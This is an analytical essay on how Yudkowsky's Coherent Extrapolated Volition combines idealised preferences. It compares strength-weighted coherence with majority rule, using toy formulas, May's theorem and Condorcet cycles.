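# Coherence in Idealised Preference Aggregation: Weighing Strength of Preference Against Majority Rule

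## What does it mean to combine what people would want if they knew more?

Idealised preference aggregation means working out what a group should get or do from what its members would want if they were better informed and had thought more carefully. Philosophers and economists have long used idealised preferences (preferences corrected for ignorance, error or haste) to explain what is good for a person and what a society should promote. The best-known recent version, usually called CEV, came out of work on artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on the points where humanity's idealised preferences agree strongly enough.

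Every view of this kind faces the problem that people may still disagree after the correction. Somebody then has to pick a rule for combining their preferences, and the choice of rule can decide the outcome. The familiar option is majority rule, which counts how many people prefer each of two options and weighs everyone equally. Yudkowsky chose a different rule for CEV, under which a few people who care a great deal can sometimes hold out against many who care a little.

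### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky starts with a small example in which exactly one of two boxes, A and B, contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks a friend for that box. The friend knows the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B.

Most of us would say that a friend who simply hands Fred box A, as he asked, isn't helping him. Yudkowsky describes what went wrong in four ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box. He will predictably wish he had chosen the other one. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and named A only because he guessed the diamond was there. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B.

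All four descriptions fit Fred's case, which is a large part of why it seems so easy. In other cases, only some of them fit. Someone who takes the worse of two jobs and never learns about the better one may feel no disappointment or regret, yet she would have chosen differently had she known. Yudkowsky builds on the last description, which is what the person would choose under better conditions.

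Knowing Fred's volition doesn't determine what his friend should do about it. The friend could tell Fred, open both boxes in front of him, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make the mistake so that he takes more care next time. Yudkowsky is strict about what humans may do to each other in the name of volition. He thinks Fred's decision should stand if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people extrapolate badly and are much too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. He thinks different precautions apply to a superhuman helper, which might grant a wish that kills the person who made it.

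The Fred who knows where the diamond is hardly differs from the Fred of today, but harder questions require imagining a Fred who has changed much more. Yudkowsky imagines him as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and his answer would probably depend on how he had lived through those years. This longer exercise produces an *extrapolated volition*, which is what a person would want if they were better informed, thought more clearly and were closer to the person they wish to be.

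### The idealising conditions

Yudkowsky asks, in what he calls poetic terms, what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we ...", and "had grown up farther together".

Fred and his boxes illustrate the first condition, knowing more. Yudkowsky's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives another example. A friend asks you for orange juice, but you find only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring the lemonade because you expect that your friend would want it if they knew what was in the refrigerator.

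Thinking faster is different because it may involve no new facts. For example, someone might plan to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with an extra week of thought would see, and prefer, a simple way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. The later account gives a more serious example, in which a person bent on revenge against the Capulet family would drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time.

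People will start to object at the third condition. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others, when his real reason is that he hates Steve. But Fred also sincerely believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If his hatred shrank as he hopes it will, he would be horrified at his earlier plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This conclusion depends heavily on the stipulation that Fred already wants to be rid of his hatred. If he were content to hate Steve, this condition would not remove his wish to kill him, and only new facts or new arguments could change it.

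Growing up farther together is the only condition that can't be applied to one person at a time. People change by living and arguing with one another, and Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include the social forces that make them kinder. He doesn't want to extrapolate the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. When he later lists the directions of extrapolation for a single individual, he includes only knowledge, consideration of arguments, and self-knowledge with some added self-control.

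The extrapolation should also count only those desires that Fred would want it to count, so he has a say in how he is idealised.

### Older relatives

These ideas had already appeared in outline. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi (1977) separated a person's "manifest" preferences, which show in behaviour, from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. A later paper by Harsanyi, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, includes a case almost the same as Fred's. Ron has pneumonia and asks for a medicine that won't work on it, and Harsanyi holds that Ron's informed preference is for the one that will.

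In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person confronts a desire with the relevant information, repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments, without influence from anyone's prestige, praise or rewards. Brandt counts a desire that survives as rational. James Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, objects that a compulsive eater may know the dangers and still crave food, so the craving passes the test. Brandt saw that deeply learned desires could resist the procedure, and he accepted that they would then count as rational. Any test that relies on information alone has this weakness. Yudkowsky's third condition seems to partly remedy it, at least for an eater who wishes he didn't have the craving.

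Peter Railton modified this approach in his article *Moral Realism* (1986). He imagines A+, a version of person A with full information and faultless reasoning about means and ends, and asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's position. What A+ wants for himself may be irrelevant, since A+ has no use for more information, for instance, while A may need it badly. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels wretched and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. Philosophers call accounts like this ideal-advisor theories.

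### Two steps, and two meanings of "coherent"

Brandt's procedure and Railton's advisor both concern one person at a time. Combining the results for many people is a second step that needs its own rule. Harsanyi defined the good of society as the sum or average of the utilities (numbers that stand for how much people want things) that represent people's true preferences. The sum and the average rank options identically as long as the number of people stays fixed. Before adding up the utilities, he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even where these were somebody's true preferences. So Harsanyi would deal with a contented hater at the second step, by refusing to count the hatred, whereas Yudkowsky removes Fred's wish to kill Steve at the first step, by extrapolating what Fred would want.

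From here on, we assume the first step is done and we know everybody's idealised preferences, but we still don't know what to do. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with two people who ask for juice when you can carry only one kind. If there is a kind they both like, you bring that. Otherwise, he suggests finding one that one person likes and the other is lukewarm about, and flipping a coin or something similar to decide who wins.

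The problem is clearer with three people. Suppose two of them slightly prefer apple juice to orange, and the third can't stand apple. Majority rule gives apple, but a rule that weighs how strongly each person feels may well give orange. More information won't help, since all three already know everything about juice. Even if the idealising has gone perfectly, we still have to decide how their preferences should count.

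Extrapolating people's preferences and combining them are not entirely separate steps. If the extrapolation supposes that people have "grown up together", then they have already argued with and influenced one another before anyone applies a rule for combining their preferences. That may bring their views closer, but we can't assume they will agree.

The word "coherent" is confusing because it has two meanings in this area. Decision theorists often use it for consistency within one person. Yudkowsky's example of inconsistency is someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The standard argument against such preferences is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out in general form. If this person starts with an onion slice, she will swap it for mushroom, and then swap the mushroom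 for pineapple. Because she prefers onions to pineapple, she will then pay a cent to trade back. She ends up with the slice she started with and a cent less, even though she preferred to make each trade.

The "coherent" in CEV mostly refers to agreement between people rather than consistency within one person's preferences. Roughly, it means that many extrapolated volitions agree strongly and clearly, without strong disagreement to counter them. Neither kind of coherence implies the other. A thousand people with perfectly consistent preferences could disagree about everything. It is also possible for everyone in a town to have the same circular preferences among pizzas, so that they agree on every pairing but each of them is still open to the money pump.

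Yudkowsky hasn't always distinguished agreement between persons from consistency within one person. In a remark reproduced in a LessWrong wiki entry, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he imagines an AI running on a single extrapolated human and says that it should act only on the coherent parts. The distinction is still useful, so below "coherence" always means agreement between persons. Yudkowsky calls self-contradiction within one person's extrapolated volition "muddle".

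The rule CEV starts with for combining preferences need not be permanent, because Yudkowsky offers CEV as an *initial dynamic*, a starting procedure that may replace itself with whatever procedure people's extrapolated volitions prefer.

### Rankings and strengths

Weighing two mild preferences against one strong one assumes that preferences have strengths, but a ranking gives only the order of the options. Suppose Anna prefers A to B and B to C. We can represent her ranking with numbers, called utilities, that are higher for the options she likes better. We could use 3, 2 and 1, or equally 100, 2 and 1, because only the order of the numbers has meaning. Utilities of this kind are called *ordinal*.

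Ordinal utilities show only the order in which a person ranks options, so it is a mistake to add or average them. The Stanford entry compares an even chance of two options numbered 2 and 4 with an even chance of two others numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But we could relabel the 5 as a 10 without changing the person's ranking of the options, and the second gamble would then average 5 and look better.

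*Cardinal* utility is a scale on which the size of the gaps has meaning as well. The usual way to construct one goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, and it uses lotteries. Put Anna's worst option, C, at 0 and her best, A, at 1. Now offer her a choice between B for certain and a ticket that gives her A with some probability and C otherwise. If the ticket is almost sure to win, she takes the ticket. If it is almost sure to lose, she takes B. Somewhere in between is a probability at which she doesn't mind which she gets. Say that it is 90%. Then B must be worth exactly as much to her as the ticket:

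u(B) = 0.9 × u(A) + 0.1 × u(C) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

On Anna's scale, B is nine tenths of the way from C to A, so moving from C to B matters nine times as much to her as moving from B to A.

Ben has the same ranking as Anna, but he is indifferent between B and the ticket when the ticket has only a 10% chance of A. This puts B at 0.1 for him, barely better than the worst outcome. Anna and Ben would both vote for A over B, but if B wins, Anna loses a tenth of the distance between her best and worst options, while Ben loses nine tenths of his. Majority rule ignores this difference, whereas a rule that is sensitive to preference strength has to use it, or something like it.

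The choice of 0 and 1 as endpoints was arbitrary. We could have put C at 1 and A at 5, and B would then have landed at 4.6. We can multiply all of a person's utilities by any positive number and add any constant, much as we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the ratios between the gaps stay the same. Because of this freedom, we can't yet use the numbers to compare Anna with Ben. Each person's top option has a utility of 1, but A might be wonderful for her and merely tolerable for him. The lottery measures the strength of one person's preference for an option relative to that person's other options.

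Some critics, including John Rawls, have objected that these utilities merely record how people feel about gambling, which has no moral significance. Harsanyi replies that what people care about usually explains their attitudes to risk. In his example, Mr X pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. This is a terrible bet in money terms, but it makes sense if he badly needs $1,000 for the deposit on a car and can easily spare $5. Likewise, someone who risks her life to escape a government that has barred her from university gives us good evidence of how much an education matters to her.

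Harsanyi seems right in cases like these. The reply is weaker for a person who just dislikes uncertainty. She might insist on a 95% chance of A before giving up a certain B, which would put B at 0.95 on her scale, though she may care about B no more than Anna does. Idealising her would remove the difference if her caution came from a mistake about the odds, but not if she had thought it over and was content to be cautious.

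## How does the original proposal define coherence?

Yudkowsky defines coherence using a few loose quantities, rather than lotteries or any other measure of utility. He calls the quantities ad hoc and expects to replace them once he has worked out more of the theory. The essay's first title, announced in *Update to Friendly AI theory* (Yudkowsky, 2004), was "Collective Volition", without the word "coherent".

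### Spread, muddle and distance

*Spread* is unpredictability in what a person's extrapolated volition would be. You might predictably want a banana tomorrow, predictably not want one, or have a 30% chance of wanting one, depending on quantum events, unknown facts or calculations too large to finish. Knowing that the chance is exactly 30% doesn't remove the spread, because there is still no single answer to whether you want a banana.

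*Muddle* is self-contradiction. You would be muddled if you wouldn't want the banana if you got it, but would complain indignantly if you didn't. Fred would be muddled in a similar way if he insisted on box A, refused to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refused to discuss what should happen if he was wrong, and was then indignant to find box A empty. Muddle doesn't require spread, since we may be able to predict with complete confidence that you'll complain whether or not you get the banana.

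*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated volition to your present self, and how firm the steps leading to it were. What you decide now is at distance zero. At short distance, you would readily agree once somebody explained. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious in hindsight. At long distance, your present self would find the volition incomprehensible, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from finding it outrageous or annoying. He puts Fred's change of mind about killing Steve at medium distance.

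Idealising a person tends to add distance, but it can either increase or reduce spread. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, you are unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City, but a nicer version of you would predictably move to Australia. The extrapolation has removed the spread but added distance, since the answer may baffle you today.

None of this yet concerns agreement between people. Yudkowsky uses a separate phrase, "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", for the condition that we can predict humanity's course. Where we can't, he wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. Convergence is easy to confuse with coherence. The LessWrong wiki entry describes CEV as a search for the desires that converge, while also reproducing Yudkowsky's remark about acting only on the coherent parts. But a population can be predictable even if its members never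 agree. If half of humanity will certainly want the Earth to have a second moon and the other half will certainly oppose it, there is no spread, but there is no coherence either.

One of the earliest objections to the proposal concerned spread. Bill Hibbard, who worked on a rival approach to safe AI, argued in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) that the extrapolation would probably fail to converge. (SIAI is the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked.) Hibbard's reason was that any prediction of what people will want is a probability distribution over possible futures, and there may be no single collective volition that holds across all of them. He added that it is hard to imagine a prediction that converges when the laws of physics aren't settled.

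The point about physics seems weak, since we don't need a final theory of physics to predict that most people would rather not be killed. Yudkowsky also describes the AI as extrapolating a range of possibilities, rather than predicting a single answer, and choosing something good enough across that range. If there is too much spread and muddle to do this, the AI is supposed to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down. Hibbard replied that if the AI gives up, the theory has no effect on the future, and somebody else may build a different AI in the meantime.

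### Agreement that strong disagreement doesn't counter

The 2004 paper defines coherence as "strong agreement between many extrapolated individual volitions". These volitions must be neither muddled nor spread in the area where they agree, and strong disagreement must not counter them. According to Yudkowsky, coherence rises as more people actively agree and as individuals support their wishes more strongly, "with stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". It falls as more people actively disagree, though muddled opponents reduce it less than clear-headed ones.

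Two of these three factors are counts of people, so numbers do matter in CEV. A thousand supporters create more coherence than a hundred who feel equally strongly. The word "actively" presumably means that people who don't care add nothing to either side. Muddle matters only in the area of agreement, so someone can be very confused about bananas without weakening their wish to stay alive.

The factor that brings in preference strength is complicated because a person can have strong emotions without a settled philosophy, or the reverse. For example, one person may be furious about zoos, while another has calmly concluded, after forty years of thought, that nobody should cage a chimpanzee. Both seem to qualify as strong supporters of closing zoos, but Yudkowsky doesn't say how to weigh anger against years of reflection. Either one may also not match what the lottery method would measure, which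 is how much risk a person would accept to get what they want.

Yudkowsky also writes that coherence reflects the "balance, concentration, and strength" of volitions. He doesn't explain "concentration", but he may mean how tightly people's wishes cluster around the same option. For example, if 60% of humanity wants a second moon but they disagree about its size, colour and orbit, there may be little agreement on any specific moon an AI could build.

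He does illustrate how wishes combine. In Belfast, as he describes it, the Catholics and the Protestants hate each other, so their wishes cancel out. But Gandhi and Martin Luther King both love everyone, so their wishes add up like the photons in a laser. He offers this as a reason to expect some coherence without the AI having to force it. But the example depends on the two hatreds having different targets. If nearly everyone hated the same small group, their wishes would add up just as well as Gandhi's and King's.

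In Yudkowsky's best-known illustration of coherence, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might be able to counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The minority both cares more and is less confused, so the example doesn't show whether either advantage would be enough without the other.

Countering a preference can block it without putting the opposing preference into effect. Suppose the 60% mildly want a second moon, but are muddled about it because they would grumble about the bright nights if they got one and about the dull sky if they didn't. The 10% are passionate stargazers who would like to get rid of the moon we have. If their opposition succeeds, there isn't enough coherence behind the second moon, so the AI doesn't make one, but it doesn't remove the existing moon either.

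A minority that only wants the sky to stay as it is does better, because blocking the second moon gives these people everything they wanted. So a block is worth more to a group the closer its wishes are to the status quo.

### Putting numbers on the 60% and the 10%

Yudkowsky says that the variables are "quantitative, not qualitative", but he gives no formula. To see what a formula would have to settle, we can make up a simple one. It is only an illustration and nothing in the paper commits him to it:

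score = share of people × strength × (1 − muddle)

Muddle runs from 0 for somebody perfectly clear to 1 for somebody who contradicts themselves completely. Give each of the 60% a strength of 1 and a muddle of 0.5, and give each of the 10% a strength of 5 and no muddle:

60% group: 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.30

10% group: 0.1 × 5 × 1 = 0.50

The smaller group wins, as in Yudkowsky's example. At a strength of 3 it would tie, with both groups scoring 0.30. Yudkowsky suggests that coherence should be easier to counter than to create. If we apply this by counting opposition double, the 10% need a strength of only 1.5 to block the second moon.

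These results depend heavily on the muddle we gave the majority. The table shows how strongly each member of an unmuddled 10% must care to match the 60%, whose strength stays at 1.

| Muddle of the 60% | Score of the 60% | Strength the 10% need | Strength needed if opposition counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

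If the majority is clear-headed, our minority with strength 5 no longer matches the 60% unless its opposition counts double. If the majority is very muddled and opposition counts double, members of the minority can block the second moon even though they care *less* than members of the majority do. Some people will find this result hard to accept, and Yudkowsky may not want it, but nothing he wrote rules it out.

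Spread would matter too. If there were only a 50% chance that the stargazers would still hold their view after extrapolation, we might halve their score to 0.25, and they would fall short of 0.30 unless opposition counted double. The shape of the formula matters as much as the numbers we put into it. If we used the square root of strength, so that caring four times as much counted only twice as much, the 10% would score about 0.22 and would need a strength of 9 to break even. The figure of 5 also assumes that we can compare how strongly different people feel, which the lottery method alone doesn't let us do.

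The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suspected that CEV had this sort of problem. His rival proposal, *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), leaves out the extrapolation and starts from the goals and beliefs people actually have. An AI then searches for one set of goals and beliefs that does well on logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to what people hold, and evidence for its beliefs. Goertzel uses "coherence" to mean the consistency and compactness of this set. Agreement between people, which is what coherence means in CEV, counts only through average similarity.

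Goertzel lists the choices that his definition leaves open, including how to measure compactness and evidence, how to weigh the four criteria against each other, and what kind of average to use. He strongly suspects that CEV would have just as many free parameters if it were stated as precisely.

The choice of average can change which set of goals is closest to the population. Suppose there are ten people and two candidate sets of goals. Set X is at distance 2 from everyone's own goals. Set Y is at distance 1 from nine people and at distance 9 from the tenth. The ordinary average distance is 2 for X and 1.8 for Y, so Y is slightly closer. But if we square the distances, average them and take the square root, the result is 2 for X and 3 for Y, so X is closer. Choosing between the two averages may seem like a technical decision, but it also determines how badly the tenth person may fare.

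Goertzel sees the free parameters as an advantage because different groups could use them to produce a family of human-friendly goal systems. That makes sense for an experimental tool, but it is less comforting if there will be only one very powerful AI. People would then have good reason to fight over the settings, and Yudkowsky wanted his starting procedure to give them no such reason. Goertzel's own scheme doesn't measure how much people care, either. One commenter, Ed Porter, suggested that it should, because people commonly think it is sometimes fair for a minority's very important desire to outweigh a majority's less important one.

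### Why blocking is easier than steering

Counting opposition double is a rough version of a rule that Yudkowsky describes more carefully. He uses *influence* to mean what the AI does to serve goals on which people's extrapolated volitions cohere. The AI needs less consensus to steer humanity away from a narrower range of futures, and more to steer humanity into a narrower range.

These rules may look like opposites, but both could follow from the idea that the AI needs more agreement when it closes off more of the future. If there were a hundred equally broad possible futures, ruling out one would leave people with ninety-nine, while steering into one would close off the other ninety-nine.

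On this reading, it doesn't matter much whether we phrase a wish as a "no" or a "yes". "Never let anyone grow old" sounds like a prohibition, but it would close off a vast number of possible futures, so it should need a great deal of agreement. But it is hard to measure how much of the future a decision closes off, because there is no obvious way to count futures and the paper doesn't supply one.

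In Yudkowsky's proposal, distance, muddle and spread also weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Suppose there is an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the prediction is wrong, protecting the cheesecakes will have wasted little, while devoting a civilisation to cheesecake would have wasted a great deal.

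The asymmetry also changes the outcome of the moon example. In the first set of numbers, the second moon scored 0.30 and removing the old moon scored 0.50. Suppose the 60% oppose removal exactly as strongly and as muddledly as they want a second moon. If opposition counts once, removal wins by 0.50 to 0.30, and only a further condition, such as the requirement that "many" people agree, could stop it. If opposition counts double, the second moon fails by 0.30 to 1.00, and removal also fails, by 0.50 to 0.60. With this double weight, the AI does nothing for any minority strength between 1.5 and 6.

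Hibbard thought he recognised this asymmetry. He had argued that an AI combining human emotions into one value should weight unhappiness more heavily than happiness, and he wrote that Yudkowsky's proposal echoed his own. But the two rules can favour different actions. Suppose a million people will be miserable unless an AI builds something new. Hibbard's weighting would make the AI more likely to build it, because misery counts extra, whereas Yudkowsky's asymmetry would make it less likely to, because building is a specific positive act and needs more agreement.

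The 60%/10% example doesn't distinguish between an AI declining to make a second moon and an AI stopping the 60% from building one themselves. To stop them, the AI would have to act, and under the definition of influence it needs some coherence to do so. Ruling out a narrow outcome takes less agreement than steering into one, but it still takes some. Yudkowsky doesn't say whether a determined 10%, with 60% mildly on the other side, would have enough. This matters a great deal to a minority that fears what other people will do, because a veto over the AI's actions wouldn't protect the minority from those people.

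### The revision, two days later

Yudkowsky soon changed his mind about the status of these rules. He jokes at the start of the paper that it should stay current until late June, when he plans to have an unexpected insight, then adds that it actually took two days. He left the original rules in place and put the correction after them.

He had realised that he was using CEV both to find a starting procedure that could determine what humanity wanted and then replace itself with the answer, and to describe a world people might enjoy living in, a "Nice Place to Live". Rules that make it easy to block things and hard to steer suit a Nice Place to Live, but they are much less suitable for a starting procedure, because they would let a minority stop people who wanted to replace it with something far better.

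This could be a serious problem under the toy formula. Suppose 90% of people have a clear but mild preference, with strength 1, for replacing the programmers' original rules. The other 10% have grown attached to those rules and oppose the change with strength 5. The majority scores 0.90. If opposition counts double, the minority scores 1.00, and the programmers' first guess at the rules stays in place.

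To avoid this, Yudkowsky suggests that a strong enough win might have to be allowed to rewrite the starting procedure completely, without political compromise. He would be happy to live in a world that required compromise over ordinary rules, but not over the rules for making rules. A requirement to compromise is itself a rule for making rules, and it would be almost impossible to abolish if people first had to compromise on how to abolish it.

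He therefore reclassified the rules about coherence and influence as *auxiliary dynamics*, meaning features that people might choose for their Nice Place to Live. His general reasons for keeping such features out of the starting procedure are that they add complexity, are guesses, and are often harder to remove than to add. The coherence rules might still appear there, but only if they didn't make it too hard to move on to something better. He adds that, for all he knows, he might scrap the whole proposal in 2005.

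So the most quoted feature of CEV, that a few people who care a lot can hold out against many who care a little, may not apply to the AI's first and most important decision. The standard there would instead be a "sufficiently strong win". Yudkowsky doesn't say how strong the win must be, or whether its strength depends on how much people care as well as on how many they are.

### Majorities after all?

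Yudkowsky says that coherence isn't simply a majority vote, but he then refers freely to majorities. When explaining why the AI should start from a collective procedure, he proposes letting "the majority volition" choose whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. He considers the danger of a "tyranny of the extrapolated majority" and asks whether we are sure we don't want a tyranny of the 95% majority. When a questioner suggests listening more to the wise and kind, he replies that deciding how to judge wisdom and kindness would take a majority vote of extrapolated volitions. He also accepts that a large majority might outvote a minority's view of its inalienable rights.

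Someone asks how the AI could predict people without simulating them in so much detail that the simulations become persons themselves. Yudkowsky answers that an approximate extrapolation might be enough. For instance, it might give 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of the population would agree with some proposition, and he thinks this might suffice for writing the next procedure. This estimate takes the form of an opinion poll and doesn't include how strongly the people on either side feel.

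One way to fit these passages together is to treat "majority" as shorthand for whichever side the balance of coherence favours. If everyone takes a side and everyone is equally clear and cares equally, strength and muddle drop out of the toy formula and only the numbers of people remain. Let *a* be the share in favour. With double weight for opposition, a proposal passes when

*a* > 2 × (1 − *a*), which means *a* > 2/3

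An 80% majority would pass easily if everyone cared equally, but the other 20% would block it if they cared just over twice as much as the majority, since 2 × 0.2 × 2 is already 0.8. So a forecast of 80% agreement isn't enough to determine whether there is coherence in the sense Yudkowsky defined. Using the percentage as shorthand works only when nobody on the losing side cares much more than the winners do, which is when we don't need a rule that accounts for preference strength.

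The revision suggests a better way to reconcile the passages. Many of the remarks about majorities concern changes to the procedure itself. The decision about chimpanzees comes up "on the next round of renormalization", his term for when the procedure rewrites itself. The vote on wisdom and kindness would change whose volitions count, and the 80% estimate is about writing a successor. He came to think that letting a minority block these decisions would do harm. Perhaps he wanted the rules to be chosen by something close to a vote, and decisions made under those rules to depend on the balance of strength and clarity.

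This is a charitable reconstruction, because Yudkowsky never says it. It also doesn't fit one of his examples. He worries that selfish volitions might vote for a rule allowing people to create and torture innocent beings on their own computers, which is an ordinary rule rather than a change to the procedure. Under his original definition, a strong minority of opponents ought to have a good chance of blocking it, but in his telling "the vote passes". It seems most likely that he hadn't settled on one way of combining volitions and used the language of voting because it was convenient.

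The voting language may also come from Yudkowsky's view that CEV concerns what extrapolated humankind would *decide* rather than what it would *want*. In *Re: Collective Volition*, a June 2004 reply to a reader on the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky (2004) explained that he regards deciding as more general, since people make decisions that a utility function can't easily describe. A crowd can want many things at once, but it needs a procedure to decide anything, and voting is the one most of us think of first. His distinction doesn't settle which procedure to choose, but it casts some doubt on any formula like ours, because a person who doesn't have a utility function may not have a precise strength of preference to put into it.

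The proposal also allows for actual voting, but only later. Yudkowsky thinks direct voting is a bad idea today because people's decisions are so far from their volitions. As people become wiser and better informed, the gap should shrink, until their direct votes could determine their volition. This argument is about whether to trust a person's own judgement or an extrapolated version of it. It doesn't settle whether votes should count equally when some voters care more than others.

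### Later statements and the consensus reading

In his later account of CEV for the website Arbital, Yudkowsky says that a CEV is "not necessarily a majority vote", and that a few people with a strong extrapolated preference might counterbalance many with a weak one. He compares this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", a bargaining scheme. The passage doesn't mention muddle, and the minority now needs only a stronger preference. He also presents the balancing as part of what "coherence" does in CEV, without the 2004 warning that it might belong only to a Nice Place to Live.

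In Yudkowsky's new example, a vegan or an animal-rights activist shouldn't need to seize control of CEV to make sure it protects animals. He doubts that most of humanity would get huge amounts of utility from hurting animals once a superintelligence exists, so even a small part of the population that strongly opposed hurting them should be enough to prevent it.

Suppose 5% of people strongly oppose hurting animals and the other 95% would mildly like to carry on, with no muddle on either side. In the toy formula, each opponent has to care 19 times as much as each supporter to balance the majority, or 9.5 times as much if opposition counts double. That isn't absurd if the 95% have only a slight preference for carrying on. But if they turned out to care a lot about hunting or traditional food, many more people would have to oppose hurting animals. The argument depends on a guess about what the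 majority will feel, and Yudkowsky presents it as a guess.

The example also goes further than the original case of the 60% and the 10%, in which the minority only countered a wish. Here the minority is supposed to be decisive in preventing an outcome, which may require the AI to stop people from doing something they would otherwise do. An activist who wanted to protect animals would hardly be satisfied with an AI that only refused to help people hurt them.

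Elsewhere in the same account, Yudkowsky describes CEV in ways that sound much closer to consensus. The AI would act to whatever extent "most existing humans" would predictably want the same things, and would do what they would "all predictably agree on". It would ignore matters on which volitions don't cohere. Nearly everyone might want to avoid being turned into paperclips by an AI, so CEV should prevent that. People probably won't agree about the best pizza toppings, so CEV should leave the toppings alone.

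Some readers have understandably taken coherence to mean agreement by nearly everyone. That reading is quite a good rough guide to when the AI would steer humanity into one specific future, since Yudkowsky demands a very high standard there. But it doesn't work for prohibitions, where he wants the AI to listen to much smaller groups, and it can't explain the case of the 60% and the 10%. If the AI needed near-universal agreement before it did anything, a wish shared by 60% of humanity would fail even if nobody opposed it. How strongly the 10% felt wouldn't matter, and Yudkowsky would have had no reason to mention it.

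## What is majority rule good for, and do its merits carry over to idealised preferences?

Yudkowsky objects to direct voting because people would vote on their present decisions, which may be far from what they would want on reflection. His objection doesn't apply to majority rule over idealised preferences, where an AI could extrapolate everyone's volition and then follow the majority. There are several good arguments for majority rule, but the people who made them were thinking of real voters, and some of the arguments get weaker when an AI works out the votes.

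### May's theorem

Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, gave the best-known formal argument. He considered a group choosing between two options. Each person enters the calculation as +1 if they prefer the first option, −1 if they prefer the second, or 0 if they don't mind. May proved that majority rule is the only way of turning these numbers into a decision that meets four conditions:

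- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible combination of votes.
- *Anonymity*: if people swap votes with one another, the result stays the same.
- *Neutrality*: if everyone switches to the opposite vote, the result switches too.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if an option is winning or tied, and somebody moves towards it while nobody else changes, that option wins.

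The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sorts other rules by which of these conditions they violate. A dictatorship violates anonymity. A rule that requires two thirds of the votes to change a law violates neutrality, because it favours the existing law. A rule under which neither side can win without two thirds of the votes violates positive responsiveness, because one changed vote may not break a tie.

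Yudkowsky's principle that coherence should be easier to counter than to create also violates neutrality, because it favours the side that opposes a proposal. But some biases may be justified. The encyclopedia's example is the presumption of innocence in a jury trial, and a presumption against closing off much of humanity's future seems defensible on similar grounds.

May's theorem is no evidence against weighing strength of preference, because voters in his framework can't express it. In the juice example, two people slightly prefer apple juice and the third can't stand apple juice. Their votes are +1, +1 and −1, and would be the same if the third person only slightly preferred orange. A rule that picks orange in the first case and apple in the second needs more information than the votes contain, so it isn't among the rules May compared.

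Anonymity only rules out giving people extra weight because of who they are. A strength-weighted rule gives the person who can't stand apple more influence than the other two because of how strongly she feels. If she swapped all of her feelings about juice, including their strength, with one of the others, the rule would still choose orange. It is anonymous in that wider sense, although someone who believes in one person, one vote may not be reassured.

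### Three options

May proved his theorem for a choice between two options. Adding a third creates a problem for majority rule, which the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose three people are deciding whether to give the Earth a second moon, give it a ring like Saturn's, or leave the sky as it is.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Moon | Ring | Present sky |
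| Tom | Ring | Present sky | Moon |
| Lucy | Present sky | Moon | Ring |

Maya and Lucy prefer the moon to the ring. Maya and Tom prefer the ring to the present sky. Tom and Lucy prefer the present sky to the moon. So whichever option the group chooses, a majority of two to one will prefer another. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the group's are circular, like those of the person choosing pizza, and somebody could run the same money pump on the group.

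If the group votes on two options at a time, the order of the votes decides the result. If the first vote is between the moon and the ring, the moon wins and then loses to the present sky. If it is between the ring and the present sky, the ring wins and then loses to the moon. Whoever sets the order can therefore pick the winner, and it would be worrying to leave that power with an AI's programmers.

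Cycles needn't be common. The encyclopedia explains that they become more likely as the number of people and options grows if all combinations of rankings are equally probable, but even small departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. They can't occur if everyone places the options along the same line, as people often do with tax rates, and likes each option less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then beats every other option.

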